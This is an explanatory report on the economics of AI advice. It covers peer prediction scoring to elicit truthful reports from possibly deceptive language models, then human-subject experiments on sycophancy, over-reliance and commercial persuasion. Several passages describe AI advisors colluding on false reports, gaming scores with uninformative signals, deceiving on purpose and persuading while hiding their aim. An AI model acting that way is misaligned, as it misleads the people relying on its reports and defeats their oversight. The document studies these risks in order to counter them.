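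Averaged over all changes, each AI earns 0.21 when both report honestly. An AI that always says "safe" while its peer reports honestly earns −0.20. Peer prediction therefore penalizes false reports and also uninformative ones, which a principal who only looked for lies might leave unpenalized.

The weakness is that the AIs can agree on something other than the truth. If both always say "safe", each scores 0.38 every time, more than it would score by reporting honestly. This advantage lasts only while the predictor assumes honest reports. Once the predictor learns that the peer always says "safe", both probabilities in the formula are 1 and the score is zero. The principal therefore has to keep the predictor's model of the AIs up to date, as well as her own.

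#### What the theorems guarantee

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. Another language model acts as the predictor, and a proper scoring rule rewards it for honest probabilities. The paper's first theorem, a version of a known result, assumes that all the AIs and predictors share prior beliefs about what answers the AIs will have. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any AI a higher expected score. This is because an honest AI's expected score equals the amount of information its report contains about its peers' reports, and distorting its answer can't increase that amount.

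The theorem allows equilibria other than honesty. As in cheap talk, the AIs could swap the words "safe" and "unsafe" and score just as well once the predictor adapted.

Their second theorem replaces the shared prior with the assumption that the beliefs of AIs and predictors are drawn from a common population. If there are enough of both, no AI can gain more than a small amount by lying, because a lie tailored to one predictor's beliefs works less well on a large and varied group. In the formula for how many are needed, one term measures how strongly one AI's answer can change the probability of another's. This term is about 1 in the running example. The other term is also 1 if prior probabilities for an answer differ by a factor of at most 2.7. Limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability would then take about 1,300 AIs and as many predictors. The experiments used far fewer, so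 the theorem doesn't explain their results.

#### Training with a much weaker predictor

For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields and removed the answers. They first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The scores came from SmolLM-135M, a predictor about 60 times smaller with no special training for the task.

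This recovered most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed. The researchers also tried training on ratings from a model that judged each answer directly. Training on peer prediction scores from the small predictor worked better than training on ratings from either the same small model or a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, the answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which the researchers had told to deceive. In practice, deceivers might not be outnumbered.

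They also tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones without any training. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. The researchers reason that a predictor able to solve a problem itself hardly needs the AI's report. A weak predictor depends on it, so an honest report helps a lot and a misleading one does a lot of damage. The pattern was similar for a model that had become deceptive through training on human ratings, without being told to deceive.

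The same effect makes peer prediction unreliable with a strong predictor. In a separate test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. When models of the same sizes served as judges, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.24. (Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong answer tend to be low.) So the principal should probably use a trusted model as a judge if it is about as capable as her advisors, and use peer prediction if her advisors are much stronger than any model she trusts. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the predictor by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers.

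### Agreement on the wrong thing

Peer prediction rewards an AI for reporting what its peers are likely to report, which isn't always what a careful expert would conclude. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who expects the others to answer "Florida" may earn a higher reward by giving that answer too.

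Evidence that is easy to judge makes this worse. In another of their examples, students grade each other's essays. A grader judges the quality of a good essay correctly 70% of the time but recognizes good writing 90% of the time. If half of the essays are good in quality and half are well written, graders who all report on quality earn an average score of 0.013 under the formula above, and graders who all report on the writing earn 0.22, about 17 times as much. Code reviewers could also earn more by reporting whether a change is neatly formatted than by reporting whether it contains a subtle fault.

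Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy assumes that experts know what less expert people will say. For example, someone who knows that the answer is Maine also knows that most people will say Florida. Under their mechanisms, an advisor therefore gives its own answer and can also give the answer a less careful advisor would give, with higher payment for information that is harder to get. In the software example, an AI could report that a quick review would find the change safe but that a closer one reveals a fault. It would then have less reason to hide the fault to match its peers.

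The results for language models also vary by subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average peer prediction scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. A principal who ranked AIs by these scores on general knowledge would tend to get the order backward.

### Collusion among advisors

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems, but both cover only an AI that deceives on its own. They name collusion as a limitation and leave it for further research. In their initial tests with four participants and Mistral-7B as the predictor, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest AIs, but two or three deceivers scored better. With the smaller SmolLM-360M, honest answers kept their advantage against two deceivers, and the results were mixed against three.

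AIs can collude without communicating. Copies of one model with the same goal may independently arrive at the same policy, and so may different models trained on similar rewards. Keeping the advisors apart is therefore not enough to prevent collusion. It may also be undesirable. Valsecchi describes a model by Asher Wolinsky (2002) in which many experts share a bias and the decision maker learns more by letting them talk within small groups. Each group chooses its report on the assumption that the report will determine the decision, and so reveals more than the experts would like.

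A subtler form of collusion can survive even if the predictor keeps learning. Suppose two AIs ignore the code and use the file name to decide which changes to call safe, approving 90% of them. Their reports always match, so if the predictor doesn't learn that the reports depend on the file name, each AI earns an average of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for honesty. A predictor that did learn this would predict each report, so both AIs would score zero. But the weak predictors that did best in the experiments are probably the least likely to learn it. The principal can block this particular scheme by showing each AI the same change under a different file name.

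## How people use AI advice compared with Bayesian updating

The methods described so far assume a principal who applies Bayes' rule correctly to the AI's reports. In experiments from 2026, people often gave good advice too little weight, but they also accepted wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have left blank. In most of these experiments the AI had no stake in what people decided, so the results are better evidence about how people weigh advice than about how they account for an adviser's motives.

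### How far a recommendation moves people

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with Bayes' rule. Its 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. They then saw an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. The recommendation was "over" for about 83% of the people over 21 and 30% of those under 21, so an "over" recommendation had a likelihood ratio of 2.75.

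| Estimate before the AI said "over" | Average estimate afterward | Estimate under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (average of those at or below 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| About 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | About 0.70 | 0.87 |

Participants reacted too little when they were unsure, not at all when the AI agreed with them, and far too much when it contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. The last column assumes that the AI's errors were independent of the participant's, which is doubtful because both judged the same photograph. Both could misjudge a 25-year-old who looks 17, so the AI's agreement was probably weaker evidence than the ratio implies. The large reaction to contradiction may also have been partly sensible. Many first estimates were close to 0% or 100%, but only 62% of all first estimates were on the right side of 50%, so people who felt certain must often have been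 overconfident.

Participants left their estimate unchanged in 79% of cases. When Kovach and colleagues fitted a distorted version of Bayes' rule to all the data, the recommendation had about half the weight that Bayes' rule would give it on the log-odds scale, though two non-Bayesian rules fitted better. At half weight, a report of "safe" from the honest AI in the running example would still raise the principal's probability to 0.82, which is enough for her to deploy. But if she thought the AI was honest with probability 0.9, the report would raise her probability only to 0.77 instead of 0.88, and she would miss a worthwhile deployment.

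The researchers told half of the participants how often the AI was right about people over and under 21, but this barely changed how they updated. Participants' final accuracy was 66% overall, compared with 76% for the AI alone.

People are also slow to learn how accurate an AI is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 participants use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but at about half the Bayesian rate. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Some carryover is reasonable, because performance on one task is evidence, though weak, about performance on another, but Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju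 expected rational users to start afresh with each task. Carryover becomes dangerous with an advisor like Sobel's "enemy", which builds trust to exploit it later.

### Advice that leans toward the user's view

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether a sycophantic AI pushes people further toward what they already think. The study had 1,510 participants and 30 decision tasks, including investing, forecasting, giving money away and supporting public policies. Each participant did ten tasks. In each task, they first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for a few minutes before deciding or decided straight away.

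The ordinary version of the AI was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But chatting with it moved people away from their leanings. Without a chat, the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the chat reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

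In some of the chats, the researchers instructed the AI to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Sycophancy therefore pushed people toward their initial views, but in the ordinary chat the other information outweighed it. One explanation the researchers offer is that people are more likely to have neglected the considerations against their own view, so hearing them makes more difference.

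These results make the spirals of false confidence in Chandra and colleagues' simulations less worrying, but they come from conversations of at most four minutes, while the simulations ran for 100 rounds. They also don't show that people updated correctly. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chat reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chat seems to have reduced them less, yet it raised people's certainty more. This fits Batista and Griffiths' prediction that agreement raises confidence without adding knowledge.

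### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. They chose six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, so that the AI's answer would almost always be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

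In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, people answered correctly 27.5% of the time without AI and 9% of the time with access to it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

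Paying for accuracy helped only a little. In the third numbered study, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, with a reminder before every question.

| | Declined | Correct | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, paid for accuracy | 41% | 27% | Loss of about 0.5 cents |
| AI available, paid for accuracy | 8% | 16% | Loss of about 6 cents |

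Payment made people consult the AI less, but those with access still rarely declined to do so. The results were similar when people saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

Participants who followed the AI's wrong advice may have had the wrong model of its errors but updated correctly on that model. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation because its advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile whenever the probability of being right is above one half, so a Bayesian who believed the AI was usually right on such questions would also have answered. A principal could similarly misjudge an AI's errors if she took its record on common questions as a guide to obscure ones.

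### Trust without a change in behavior

People's opinions of an advisor can be a poor guide to how much it influences them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied 572 people, most of whom had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

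Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisors, by 0.92 standard deviations. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The estimates are uncertain by about £4 each way, so a modest effect remains possible.

The AI may have had little influence because it adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. It also affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Participants who found their advisor more sycophantic tended to find it less manipulative, so a principal can't count on feeling manipulated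 when her advisor is sycophantic.

### When the AI has something to sell

The experiments so far rarely varied the AI's goal, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did. Its 2,012 participants each chose an e-book to receive from a real catalog. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship gave no information about a book's quality.

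| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| AI with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| AI with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% when people were told about the motive was not statistically significant. Without the warning, only 22% of those using the persuasive AI noticed any bias, and 15% did when it was hiding its aim. A supra-Bayesian who saw the label would have given the AI's enthusiastic recommendation much less weight, but perhaps still some, because the AI could have picked the sponsored book that suited her best.

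It is unclear how much this steering harmed people. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those who had faced the persuasive AI kept theirs about as often as the others. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. People may not have cared much which book they got, and they might be more suspicious when making a costly decision.

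The table below shows how far each experiment bears on strategic advice.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | The AI's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Kovach and colleagues | Whether people knew the AI's error rates | To classify ages |
| Biswas and colleagues | The AI's accuracy on each task | None (scripted answers) |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Access to the AI and how strongly it supported the user | To advise, or also to reassure |
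| Marcoccia and colleagues | Access to wrong answers and payment for accuracy | To answer the question |
| Maier and colleagues | Whether the advisor was an AI, a person or absent | To advise |
| Salvi and colleagues | Instructions to persuade, disclosure and concealment | To sell certain books, in the persuasion groups |

Experiments in which the AI has no strategic motive measure how much weight people give its advice, which a strategic advisor would need to know. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that experts moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate on average, whether doing so would improve or worsen their own. As explained earlier, an advisor that knows this weight can offset it by exaggerating. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* tested a benign version of this with 69 people making forecasts. An AI advisor shifted its recommendation to offset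 the known error of a second AI, and people's final forecasts improved on average. An advisor with worse aims could use the same method.

None of these experiments lets people and a self-interested AI adapt to each other over many decisions, so they can't show whether people would eventually learn to discount the AI's advice correctly. In earlier laboratory work on cheap talk between people, receivers sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little, according to the summary in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026).

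### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

Bayes' rule requires a prior that doesn't already reflect the AI's report. If the principal reads "safe" before forming her own view of the change, the report has probably influenced that view, and updating on the report would count it twice. She should therefore write down her probability first and not show it to the AI.

Recording an estimate before seeing the AI's advice isn't enough, because the person may then refuse to change it. Kovach and colleagues' participants recorded their estimates first and mostly kept them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure in which the person doesn't have to combine the AI's judgment with their own. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the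 tie.

They compared this procedure with ordinary advice-taking on ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They simulated the procedure by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

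The gain comes from how disagreements are settled. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right. People who saw its advice switched to the right answer in only 34% of these cases, while independent tiebreakers chose it in 71%. In another 13 cases, the AI disagreed and was wrong. People who saw its advice kept their right answer in 80% of these cases, but tiebreakers chose the right answer in only 47%. Across all 34 disagreements, advice-taking settled about 18 correctly and tiebreaking settled about 21.

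A simple model shows when advice-taking wins. Let H be a person's accuracy without help and A the AI's, and suppose all errors are independent. Let k be how often an advice-taker keeps a right answer against wrong advice, and s how often she switches from a wrong answer to right advice. Then

accuracy with a tiebreaker = HA + H(1 − A) × H + (1 − H)A × H

accuracy with advice-taking = HA + H(1 − A) × k + (1 − H)A × s

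The two formulas are the same except that the first has H where the second has k and s. Advice-taking does better when people are better at judging the advice than a second person is at judging the case. This can happen when people's own accuracy is close to chance. In one dataset, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%. The model predicts about 70% accuracy for the tiebreaker procedure, while always accepting the AI's answer would give 87%. When the AI also explained its advice, advice-taking did better than the tiebreaker procedure in 3 of 16 comparisons, all three on these reviews.

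A supra-Bayesian would also weight each opinion by its accuracy. With even prior odds and independent errors, two people who are each right 75% of the time balance an AI that is right 90% of the time, because their odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, the same as the AI's. If the people are less accurate, she should side with the AI against both of them. The tiebreaker procedure doesn't require these accuracy estimates, but it requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

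Independence protects the principal's judgment from the AI, but it doesn't remove the AI's motive to report strategically. Suppose the company's reviewers are right about 80% of changes, safe or unsafe, and it deploys whatever the procedure approves. With one reviewer alone, the company would gain an average of 0.16 per change. With the honest AI that is right 90% of the time, the procedure raises the average gain to 0.44. If the AI always says "safe", an unsafe change is approved when at least one of the two reviewers misses the problem. This happens for 36% of unsafe changes, and the average gain falls to zero. The company therefore still needs a model of the AI's errors before it gives the AI a vote.

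### Language models as receivers

The principal could also have a language model do the updating. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as the court in trials from the Old Bailey records. A fixed script revealed the evidence in three rounds, starting with the items either most or least favorable to conviction. The models stated their beliefs and chose whether to convict.

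The larger models came moderately close to Bayes' rule without instructions to follow it. In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, their beliefs correlated with the calculated Bayesian ones, while smaller models' beliefs were noisier. But the models convicted more often when the strongest evidence for guilt came first, even when the researchers told them to update by Bayes' rule. Only the final round is a fair test of this order effect, because by then a model has seen the same evidence in either order. In the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of trials under one order and 22% under the other, but much of that gap could be a correct response to different evidence.

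An advisor that knew about this weakness could put its most persuasive evidence first. The principal could guard against this by giving the model the evidence in several orders, or by asking it for the likelihood ratio of each item and multiplying the ratios in ordinary software. Training can also help. When Cheng and colleagues trained three small models to follow stated updating rules, the models' average error fell on rule settings they hadn't seen. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.24 to 0.18.

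The experiment doesn't test whether a model allows for an advisor's motive, because the script eventually revealed all the evidence instead of omitting some selectively. The simulated juror that Wei and colleagues used to train persuasive prosecutors was much too credulous on this point. A principal who delegates her updating should therefore test the receiving model on reports from an advisor with a known motive, and specify the advisor's error process instead of relying on the model to infer it.
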